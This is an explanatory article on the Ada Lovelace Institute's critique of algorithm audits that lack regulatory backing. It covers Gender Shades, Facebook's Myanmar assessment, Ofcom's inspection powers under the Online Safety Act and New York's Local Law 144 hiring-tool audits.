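# The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique of AI audits that lack regulatory backing

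## 2020: what an audit is, and what it cannot do without legal powers

An algorithm audit examines an algorithmic system, or the organisation around it, against a stated question, rule or norm. The system might rank job applicants, flag families to a child welfare office or pick the posts that people see on a social network. Companies audit their own products, consultancies sell audits as a service, academics and journalists carry them out uninvited, and some legislatures have begun to require them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has written about such audits since 2020 and has grown more sceptical of them. It later argued, though not yet in 2020, that audits cannot secure accountability unless the auditors are independent, standards exist, and a regulator can compel access and act on the findings.

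The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, a charity whose volunteers are mostly data scientists, wrote *Examining the Black Box* mainly for policymakers. It came out in April 2020. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on social policy, funds the Institute and set it up in early 2018 with partners that included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK.

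### Four practices under two names

Policymakers at the time were calling for "algorithm audits" and "algorithmic impact assessments", often without much detail about what either would involve. The Ada Lovelace Institute traced part of the confusion to the word "audit". Computer scientists had borrowed it from social science, where an audit study is a field experiment, such as sending employers identical job applications under different names and comparing the results. Most other people know the word from finance, where an auditor checks an organisation's accounts. A politician who asks for an audit of a platform probably expects something like a financial audit, but may get something like the job-application experiment.

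The Institute divided algorithm audits into bias audits and regulatory inspections. It divided algorithmic impact assessments, which study a system's effects on people and society, into risk assessments and impact evaluations.

| Practice | Who does it | When | Access | Maturity, as judged in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | After deployment | Usually inputs and outputs alone | More established, but limited in scope |
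| Regulatory inspection | Regulators, audit and compliance professionals | After deployment, possibly ongoing | The whole system, through cooperation or legal compulsion | Emerging for regulators, further along in tech firms' compliance teams |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Creators or commissioners of the system | Before deployment, possibly ongoing | Non-public details, from the inside | Familiar from other fields, unproven for algorithms |
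| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | Some operator data, such as who was subject to the system | Familiar from policy research, unproven for algorithms |

A bias audit tests one hypothesis. The auditor picks a trait, usually one that discrimination law protects, and compares how the system treats different groups of people. Outsiders can often do this without the company's help, though the Institute later listed six technical methods that need quite different levels of access. The test is narrow, so an audit that finds no gender bias leaves race, age and everything else untested.

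A regulatory inspection covers the whole system and the people around it. The inspector may run a bias audit, but may also demand data about users, question developers, read the code and look at how staff use the results. This needs the operator's cooperation, so the Ada Lovelace Institute expected inspections to be carried out by professionals working with the developers or by regulators with statutory powers. Statutory powers are those that legislation gives to a public body, such as the power to demand data, enter premises, interview staff or impose fines. The Institute gave the example of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which was then drafting an auditing framework for AI.

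In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew the opposite contrast. It praised regulators' inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago, for their narrow objectives. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an inspector can examine an entire organisation and still ask only whether it broke a particular rule.

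The 2020 report's main example of risk assessment was Canada, where officials must complete an online questionnaire about an automated decision system, and the resulting risk level determines what else they have to do. The rule took effect in the month the report came out, and nobody had published a case study of the questionnaire in use. Impact evaluation had at least one worked example. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare staff a tool that scores the risk to children in reported cases, and Stanford researchers compared outcomes before and after. Accuracy rose moderately among cases staff chose to investigate and fell slightly among those they turned away, with no large or consistent differences by race or age. The Institute also passed on a worry that this study had lent the practice legitimacy and so encouraged more of it.

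### Who the auditor works for

In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, the company contracts an outsider to examine it, and in a third-party audit, the outsider has no contract with the company. The 2020 report describes all three arrangements without using these labels, which became common later.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, count regulators as third parties alongside researchers, journalists and civil society groups, but say that a state body auditing the state's own systems is not genuinely independent. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, use only two categories and call anyone with a contract an internal auditor. The "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires for very large platforms are internal by that test. The word "independent"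 in an audit law may therefore mean no more than second-party, depending on who hires the auditor.

More independent auditors usually have less access. Employees can see everything but are the least free to criticise the company. Outsiders without a contract can publish what they like, but Birhane and colleagues note that they struggle to get information and are exposed to retaliation from the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on the experience of environmental and social ratings of companies to point out that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits too, even without a contract. Much of the case for statutory powers rests on this trade-off, because a regulator that can compel disclosure gets something close to an employee's view without being paid by the company.

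### What the Institute found missing

The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that companies could run bias audits on themselves or pay someone else to, and that these auditors would have a better view than outsiders. But it thought such audits could bring only limited accountability and challenge without independence. It also noted that most tech firms lacked the capacity to do the work properly and seemed to have too little incentive to pay for it. This was roughly all of its criticism of private auditing in 2020, and it was hedged. The Institute also worried that outside researchers and journalists depend on funders, who can influence what gets audited.

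Auditors also had few standard benchmarks for bias. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had some for facial recognition but none yet for systems that process language, and any benchmark could miss the way discrimination depends on context. Regulators had no developed method for inspecting algorithms at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that one standard method was possible, because algorithms do tasks as different as moderating social media posts and high-frequency trading. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini pointed out in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that without widely used standards, outsiders have trouble verifying a company's claim that its product has passed an audit, whoever the auditor was.

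On legal powers the Ada Lovelace Institute asked a question and left it open. What powers do regulators need, and should the law define them for everyone or sector by sector? It listed three areas:

- auditability by design, which would mean building systems so that somebody can inspect them later
- compelled disclosure of information
- enforcement

It also cited a recommendation from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, that Britain's planned online harms regulator should be able to give independent experts secure access to platform data. Parliament has since created some legal powers to audit, at least for online platforms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, conduct its own audits.

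These were gaps and research questions, and the Institute did not claim that private auditing had failed. Its recommendations were consistent with this. It urged civil society groups to continue bias audits and publish their methods, and asked companies to publish case studies of their risk assessments and let independent researchers evaluate them. It also wanted evidence on whether any of the four practices helps to govern algorithms.

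### Gender Shades

The report's main example was an audit done without legal powers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classify a face in a photograph as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). The two existing test sets that the researchers checked were unsuitable because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. So they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale. They ran the test on publicly available services in April and May 2017.

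The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. No product had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The African parliaments' photographs tended to be of lower quality, which could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African pictures alone, which were sharp and consistent, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men of any skin type or on lighter-skinned women, but it got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong.

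Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%.

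Amazon and Kairos are not a proper control group for measuring the audit's effect, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is fairly direct evidence that the audit had an effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute took its explanation from Raji and Buolamwini, who argued that naming the products raised public pressure and that covering several competitors at once gave each a reason not to be left behind. The companies also had time to react, because the auditors had sent them the paper, with the names removed, about two months before its public release.

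Two things temper the result. IBM's product still got about 17% of darker-skinned women wrong after the update, and no rule obliged the company to go lower. And Gender Shades looks like an exception. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, reviewed audits by journalists, law firms, consultancies and others, and concluded that effects on companies or policy were "fairly uncommon". (It was not a perfectly pure third-party audit either: the paper gives Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research.)

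### Facebook in Myanmar

The report's counter-example, covered in two sentences and a footnote, is an assessment of Facebook's impact in Myanmar. Facebook commissioned it in 2018 from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. United Nations investigators found that same year that people had used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited the country twice and consulted around 60 people. They stated that the assessment was not an audit, since they applied no auditing standard, did not examine all the records, and reached no conclusion on how well Facebook carried out its own policies. It is closest to a second-party impact evaluation.

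Facebook published the findings itself. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) conceded for the company that it had not done enough before 2018. He reported that Facebook had added 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and was itself now finding 63% of the hate speech it acted on, up from 13% in late 2017. BSR had called for a stand-alone human rights policy, and Warofka said only that the company was looking into one.

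The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that Facebook then took actions that contradicted BSR's recommendations. It did not specify the actions, but its footnote cites a Guardian article from February 2019, the month Facebook banned four of Myanmar's ethnic armed groups. BSR had advised Facebook to narrow its definition of a terrorist organisation to exclude legitimate combatants, "such as officially recognized ethnic armed organizations". The ban is presumably the contradiction, though it is debatable whether the four groups qualified for that exclusion. The ban is weak evidence that Facebook ignored the assessment as a whole, since the company said it had acted on several other recommendations.

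Others thought the assessment was the weak part. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on an international law blog, pointed out that under the UN's principles a business should "identify and assess" its impacts, whereas BSR had set out to "identify and prioritize" them. As a result, past harm got little scrutiny. The AI Now Institute later wrote that critics had widely dismissed the exercise as "ethics washing". Facebook could also withdraw the improvements. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* cites the company's own data showing a sharp fall in proactive moderation after Mark Zuckerberg announced a "more speech, fewer mistakes" approach.

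BSR's assessment was public and named Facebook on its cover, so publicity and naming do not by themselves separate the two cases. The cases also differed in who controlled the publicity and what it contained. Buolamwini and Gebru released their own results, with error rates that a second team could measure again a year later. Facebook released BSR's findings alongside its own commentary, and they consisted of recommendations, which are much harder to score. Competition is the clearer difference. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ appeared side by side in one table and sold much the same service. BSR looked at Facebook alone, in a country where it had around 20 million users, and no rival stood to gain from a bad report. The remedies probably mattered as well, because a more accurate classifier is a better product, while deciding which armed groups may post during a conflict mostly causes trouble for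 a company.

Two cases cannot show which of these factors mattered. In both, though, the company decided how far to act on the findings, because no public authority could use them to order a remedy. The Institute next looked at bodies that might have that power. According to SCL's *Ada Lovelace Institute report* (2020), a notice from the Society for Computers and Law, the Institute planned workshops on regulatory inspection in three fields: digital media platforms, pricing and competition, and equalities.

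## 2020 to 2021: how a regulator could inspect a platform

The Ada Lovelace Institute ran the first of those workshops on 6 August 2020 with Reset, an organisation that wants governments to regulate the market for online information more closely. They invited regulators, academics and policymakers to work out what an inspector would need to examine a social media platform, with COVID-19 misinformation as the test case. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had announced measures against it that spring, but outsiders had trouble telling whether these worked. The campaign group Avaaz found that 41% of the false material it analysed was still on Facebook without a warning label.

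The participants considered two possible faults: a recommendation system that promotes false claims and a moderation system that misses them. For either one, they thought an inspector would need evidence about the company's policies (what it counts as harmful and how it promises to respond), its processes (how staff and software carry out the policies) and the outcomes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's subsequent briefing, *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms*, recommended that a regulator be able to demand all of this evidence and fine companies that fail to provide it in time. It also recommended that the regulator be able to bring in outside experts, much as Britain's financial regulator can require a report from a third party. These recommendations went further than the Institute had in April, when it only asked what powers regulators need.

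The participants also expected companies to resist in less obvious ways. A company could pick a flattering dataset or manipulate what it sends to the inspector, and employees might feel unable to speak freely in interviews. The briefing overstated the idea's novelty by claiming that nobody had yet carried out a regulatory inspection of an algorithm. Computer scientists had already reviewed Trivago's hotel rankings for the Australian competition authority's court case, a case the Institute described a year later.

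In March 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was studying how algorithms harm consumers. In its *Response to the Competition and Markets Authority call for information* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that a regulator could maintain datasets between investigations and pay a national panel of users to share what platforms show them. The regulator could then compare this outside data with what the company supplies, which would partly address the worry about manipulation.

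Parliament was by then examining the draft Online Safety Bill, which would put Ofcom in charge of online safety. In written evidence that September, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for Ofcom to have the power to run technical audits "whenever Ofcom deems appropriate". It also wanted Ofcom to be able to monitor platforms continuously, which it thought the draft did not allow.

The Institute told Parliament that civil society groups and academic labs had conducted the overwhelming majority of the audits in its survey, and that industry labs had conducted none. The survey relied on published work, so it would have missed any audits that companies kept private, which outsiders could not use. Regulators later heard that some companies do audit their own systems.

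In the same evidence, the Institute complained that some voluntary audits were bad-faith attempts to mislead the public, citing an article about HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue had hired the auditing firm ORCAA and then announced that the audit found no bias. The two had reportedly agreed to examine only one use of the product, which left out its facial analysis. Yet the Institute also named ORCAA as a notable example of the specialist firms already in the market. Presumably it blamed the auditor less than the arrangement, in which the client sets the scope and writes the publicity.

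### Six methods, one question

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (December 2021) describes six auditing methods, nearly all developed by academics and journalists, and assesses what a regulator could do with each. The methods are easiest to compare on a single question that Ofcom might ask, such as whether a platform recommends self-harm content to accounts registered as belonging to 14-year-olds.

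| Method | Can an outsider use it? | Can the platform block it? | What a regulator could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| User survey | Yes | No | Money for a representative sample |
| Scraping audit | Yes, mostly on public pages | Yes, by changing the page layout or enforcing its terms of use | Clear legal authority |
| Sock-puppet audit | Yes | Yes, by detecting and closing the accounts | Clear legal authority, and pressure on platforms to allow realistic test profiles |
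| Crowd-sourced audit | Yes, at considerable cost | Partly, by changing the page's code | Money for a panel, or an order that the platform run one |
| API audit | Only where the company offers an API | Yes, by restricting the API | Compelled access to internal data |
| Code audit | Rarely, except for open-source software | Yes, by refusing | Compelled access to the code |

A user survey needs nothing from the platform. Ofcom would ask a sample of 14-year-olds what they had seen. It surveyed adults this way in 2020, and respondents named social media as one of the largest sources of COVID-19 misinformation. The answers would give a rough idea of where to look next. But people misremember, and on a subject like self-harm many would feel pressure not to answer truthfully. A child may also not know whether the algorithm recommended a post or a friend shared it. The sample would not quite match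 the question either, because some 14-year-olds will have registered as adults.

In a scraping audit, a program loads web pages and copies their contents. It could search for a self-harm term every day and count how many of the top results encourage self-harm. Researchers have used scraping to test whether workers' race and gender correlated with their search ranking on the job sites TaskRabbit and Fiverr. Scraping is a poor way to find out what the 14-year-olds are shown, because recommendations depend on who is logged in and a scraper typically sees either public pages or one researcher's account. A harmless redesign of the site can also break the program. The Institute considered whether the law should make platforms easier to scrape, but noted that this would also help people collect personal data for harmful purposes. Clearview AI, for example, had built its facial recognition tool from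 scraped photographs.

Sock puppets, which are accounts that a program operates while posing as a user, fit the question much better and come closer to an experiment than any other outsider method. An auditor could register one group of accounts as 14-year-olds and another as 30-year-olds, make both click on the same things, and record what the platform recommends. If the younger accounts receive self-harm content, that answers the basic question. Comparing the two groups shows whether registering as a child makes any difference.

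A sock-puppet audit uses a program to imitate a user, such as a 14-year-old, so its results depend on how the auditor scripts the account's behaviour. A platform may also guess a user's age from that behaviour instead of trusting the age given at registration. The Institute therefore wanted Ofcom to encourage platforms to let auditors simulate users with particular inferred traits. It was less worried about sock puppets distorting the system they are testing, since they are a tiny share of users on a large platform.

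A crowd-sourced audit replaces the programs with real people, who agree to let a browser extension or a special browser record what they see. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, paid more than 2,000 Americans to join Citizen Browser, an audit of this kind that covered Facebook and YouTube. The Institute considered this stronger evidence of real experience than sock puppets provide. But The Markup's developers had to keep rewriting the software as Facebook's pages changed, and there were concerns that some of the changes made collection harder. The tools had also worked only on desktop computers, so a panel of 14-year-olds would reveal nothing about what they watched on their phones, which is probably most of what they watch. The panel also could not establish why a post appeared, because friends and other unseen factors shape a feed too. The regulator could instead order the platform to run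 the panel, but it would then have to trust the platform's figures.

The remaining two methods depend on the company. An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. Gender Shades was an API audit, since the companies sold access to their classifiers that way. A social media company's public API often leaves out data a regulator needs, but with the right powers, Ofcom could order the company to build a private one. The Institute imagined an API that would give Ofcom the feeds of a sample of real users, with their ages but not their names. Ofcom could then measure how often self-harm content reaches 14-year-olds' accounts, whereas sock puppets give only an indication. But because the company would build the API, the data might not match what users see. Ofcom would have to check it by scraping, or get access to the API that the website itself uses.

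In a code audit, the auditor reads the system's code, or a plain-English version of it (pseudocode), and may run the code on test inputs. This can reveal whether the recommender uses a user's registered age, whether it filters out posts labelled as self-harm, and what it is designed to maximise. The Institute was fairly discouraging about this method, even with full access to the code. Harmful recommendations usually arise from the way the code interacts with data, so an inspector is very unlikely to find a line of code that sends self-harm posts to children. At large companies, even the engineers rarely understand how all parts of the platform work. The Institute thought interviews with the developers would probably reveal about as much as a code audit.

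Code audits work better on small, self-contained systems. One review of a program for analysing DNA evidence found an undisclosed function that discarded data and could wrongly count people as matches. This is also a reason not to settle for pseudocode, because a company's own summary might well omit such a function and an inspector cannot check the summary without the code.

No single method would be enough, so Ofcom would probably want to combine them. It could use sock puppets to show, with fairly few resources, that the problem exists, a private API to measure how many children it affects, and interviews and code to help explain it. On this view, compelled access matters more for measuring and explaining a harm than for discovering it. But discovery still depends on the platform tolerating it. In 2021 the research group AlgorithmWatch stopped monitoring Instagram after what it described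 as threats from Facebook, and Facebook cut off access for New York University researchers studying political advertising.

### Private auditors under a regulator

The Institute recommended that legislators give regulators explicit powers to inspect platforms, including by running technical audits and monitoring behaviour over time. It also recommended giving regulators enough money to hire data scientists. It warned that a technical audit would not be enough without documents and interviews. It wanted regulators to have the power to make platforms share data with outside auditors, and to fine platforms that disrupt independent audits or refuse to conduct them.

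The Institute's other main proposal was a market of independent auditors. A regulator could order a platform to undergo an audit by a firm the regulator had vetted. The Institute described this market as an economic opportunity for governments. So in 2021 it was comfortable with private auditing, provided a regulator backed it. It did not specify who would pay, but it wrote of auditors "that platforms can turn to", which suggests the platform would be the client. That would make these second-party audits, although the Institute called the auditor a third party.

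A few months later, four British regulators (the CMA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority) took up the same idea in *Auditing algorithms* (2022). This Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum discussion paper is not a statement of their policy. It is based partly on 14 expert interviews and a workshop held with the Ada Lovelace Institute, so its agreement with the Institute is not entirely independent.

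The regulators thought that delegating audits to private firms would mean losing some control over the audits, which they called a weaker form of regulation, but would allow far more systems to be audited than a regulator's own staff could cover. They concluded that third-party audit "may be better used as a complement" to regulators' own assessments than as a substitute. They were not fully consistent, because later in the paper they allowed that an effective audit market could possibly substitute for formal regulation in some areas.

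Some people whom the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum consulted feared that the existing audit market was a "wild west" in which anyone could set up as an auditor. Others said that an auditor paid by the organisation it audits has little reason to find fault, and the regulators compared this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. The regulators also wrote that an audit without agreed standards can offer only advice, not assurance.

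They responded with six hypotheses for consultation. Regulators might:

- clarify how an external audit can help a company to demonstrate compliance
- publish guidance on conducting audits
- help standards bodies turn legal duties into testable criteria
- set up secure channels through which auditors and the public can report harms
- accredit auditors
- make more use of sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision

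All six are about making audits better or more useful, and none would by itself force a company to open its systems. The regulators discussed compulsory access elsewhere in the paper, but said it would depend on each regulator's remit and that they would have to weigh the costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute had been much firmer about compulsory access, at least for online platforms.

### The powers Ofcom received

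Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act 2023* in October of that year, giving Ofcom most of what the Institute had requested on its behalf. Ofcom can audit a company to check whether it is complying or to assess the risk that it will fail to comply, so it does not have to wait for a breach. The company may have to let Ofcom's staff enter its premises, watch the service in operation, and inspect documents and equipment, and it may have to explain what they find. Ofcom can also appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert, to report to it. If Ofcom wants the report to understand a risk rather than to investigate a failure, it must first consider that the provider may be at risk of breaking the rules.

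For the question about 14-year-olds, Ofcom's most useful power is probably remote inspection. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* explains that Ofcom can inspect how a platform's algorithm works in real time, and gives recommendations to children as an example of when it might. Ofcom could learn far more this way than from scraping or sock puppets.

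Ofcom must give at least 28 days' notice of an audit under the Act, which gives a company time to change what the auditors will find. During the audit, Ofcom can interview only staff who are willing, although a separate power, covered in its *Online safety information gathering guidance*, lets it require people to attend an interview. Ofcom can enter business premises without a warrant, but it must give seven days' notice. A regulator can use sock puppets without notice, so they would remain useful even if it had all these powers.

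Outside auditors gained less. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally obstruct an inspection or to ignore an inspector's requirements without a reasonable excuse. This protects people acting for Ofcom, but it would not help university researchers locked out by a platform, which the Institute had wanted fines to deter.

### How Ofcom has used them

Ofcom spent much of the period after the Act on preparation. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that it had taken on 450 people for online safety and spent a year and a half writing codes of practice, because it could not measure companies' conduct or enforce anything until the codes existed (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said Ofcom was now moving on to compliance, needed more resources, and might ask the government for more powers.

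Ofcom's best-known actions so far have been demands for information and formal investigations, rather than audits under the Act. In July 2026 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok was failing to protect children from harmful content. La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026) reports that Ofcom objected in particular to TikTok's method of inferring users' ages from their behaviour and metadata. Ofcom told companies using such methods to switch to better ones without delay or prove with reliable evidence that their current ones are highly effective. TikTok replied that it was confident it complied. The case matters for the 14-year-olds because protections for children do little for a child the platform mistakes for an adult.

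Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. Cheshire counted X among the companies that had changed their behaviour. But X supplied the figures in the report itself, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had said in 2020 that this kind of evidence lacks independent verification. Ofcom would have to use its other powers to check the figures.

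Companies have also gone to court. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called Ofcom's requests for data "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. Two weeks later, Cheshire told the committee that Meta had sued Ofcom three times and that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. The Institute had worried mainly that regulators would lack the legal right to inspect platforms, but Ofcom has that right and still has to defend it against companies with far more lawyers.

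There is little sign yet that children see less harmful material. Ofcom published the first report the Act required of it on the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in late October. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, said the report had found no significant change in children's exposure nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. This is weak evidence against inspection powers, because nine months is a short time and Ofcom was still building up its enforcement. But it does suggest that putting the powers into law was not enough to make platforms change quickly.

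## 2023 to 2024: what happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 let the Ada Lovelace Institute study what happens when a law makes companies buy algorithm audits. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. Employers that use certain software to decide whom to hire or promote must have an outsider test it for bias every year and publish the results. No earlier law had required bias audits of commercial machine-learning systems. The law's sponsor, councilwoman Laurie Cumbo, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices.

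### How the law works

An employer first has to work out whether the law covers its software. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and which "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that wrote and enforces the detailed rules, defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. As Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, two employers can use the same program and only one may need an audit.

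If the law applies, the employer must commission a bias audit from an independent auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The vendor that built the tool does not have to commission one. The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but need not look at age, disability or religion. The employer then posts the results on its website and notifies candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates have no general right to have a person assess them instead.

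The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 a day for a violation, though the law is unclear about whether this applies per tool, per applicant or per job posting. Once the employer has published the audit and the notice, the law requires nothing further. According to the city agency's guidance, an employer may keep using a tool even if the audit finds it discriminatory. Wright and colleagues add that enforcement depends on complaints, because the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative.

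The law therefore relies on publicity. Candidates could avoid employers with bad results, and employers could press vendors for fairer tools. Publicity worked for Gender Shades, but its researchers chose which products to test and released the results themselves, whereas employers in New York decide whether there are any results to publish.

### The impact ratio

The main number in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who get through to the next stage, and then divides it by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 700 women and 300 men apply and the employer selects 100 of each:

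- selection rate for women: 100 / 700 = 14.3%
- selection rate for men: 100 / 300 = 33.3%
- impact ratio for women: 14.3 / 33.3 = 0.43

A ratio below 0.8 suggests "disparate impact" under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that handles discrimination at work. Disparate impact can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Employers may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not fully protect them. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule or set any other minimum, but most of the auditors the Institute's researchers interviewed had to deal with the rule because their clients worried about it.

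The calculation requires demographic data on applicants, which many employers do not record. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, since about half of Americans are. In the example above, this would give a selection rate of 100 / 500 = 20% for both sexes and an impact ratio of 1.0, hiding the disparity. The assumption can also create a false disparity. If 700 men and 300 women apply and the employer selects 20% of each, the true ratio is 1.0, but assuming an even split gives 0.43.

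When a tool produces scores instead of decisions, as many do, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. One published audit, of a tool used by the broadcaster NBC, covers about four million applicants, and its lowest ratio is 0.82, for Native American men. This measure is fairly crude. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median, yet one could get nearly all the interviews if the employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

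### What the auditors reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the law with Data & Society, an American research institute. For their research paper, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024, most of whom worked for firms that sell audits or related services. They had sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a policy paper published that June, drew recommendations from the same interviews. It is much blunter than the Institute's earlier reports and concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of audits that made hiring fairer.

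One problem was the auditors' lack of independence. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and *Working it out*, the Institute's own announcement of the project, described the employer as the customer. These are therefore second-party audits, although both papers call them third-party. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had even conducted audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent.

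The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some sold advice on improving the results along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should only assess. Two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. But one auditor argued that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. The Institute had described this trade-off between access and independence in 2020, and Local Law 144 did little to resolve it.

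The law also set no standard for auditors. Anyone without a financial stake could do the work, and the interviewees had backgrounds as different as software engineering and occupational psychology. One firm followed an international standard for assurance work and draft criteria from another organisation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, derives its own criteria from the text of the law and their experience. The city had standardised the calculations but given little guidance on which data to use. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's dataset that "would give stellar results".

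Auditors found getting data the hardest part. Employers are legally responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the data, and some refused to share it or relied on non-disclosure agreements. One auditor reported having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients claimed they could not be biased because they did not collect data on sex or ethnicity. Auditors sometimes guessed these traits from applicants' names, which the city's rules prohibit.

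The Institute's two publications give different reasons why vendors have no duties under the law. Groves and colleagues point mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since vendors are often based elsewhere, whereas the Institute blames lobbying in its policy paper. The difference matters for other governments because a national legislature could avoid much of the jurisdiction problem by regulating vendors directly, but it would still face the same lobbyists and probably others.

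There is better evidence of industry pressure on the scope of the law. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

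Wright and colleagues, who included two of the *Auditing Work* researchers, tried to measure how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

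It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice:

- the employer does not use an automated tool
- it uses one but has not heard of the law
- it has decided that its tool is out of scope
- it is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one
- it has an audit but has chosen not to publish it
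- it has an audit and sends the notice by email or post
- it has published the documents somewhere hard to find

Some employers that posted no audit violated the law and others did not, but outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

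*Code & conduct* is less careful about this. The Institute compares about 20 published audits with the city's roughly 200,000 employers and concludes that the fines were too small. But nobody knows how many of those employers use a tool the law covers, so the comparison proves little. The Institute acknowledges the problem on the next page.

The evidence that some employers avoided publishing bad results is stronger. Several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8, yet auditors had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that threshold. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were selecting which audits to publish,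 but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if they were.

Employers with bad results also had a good reason not to publish them. At $1,500 a day, a year without publishing would cost at most $547,500, assuming the agency imposed a single fine each day. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 would give evidence to the EEOC and to rejected candidates' lawyers, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost far more than the fines. An employer with good results risks much less by publishing, so the published audits are most likely to cover the tools that least need scrutiny.

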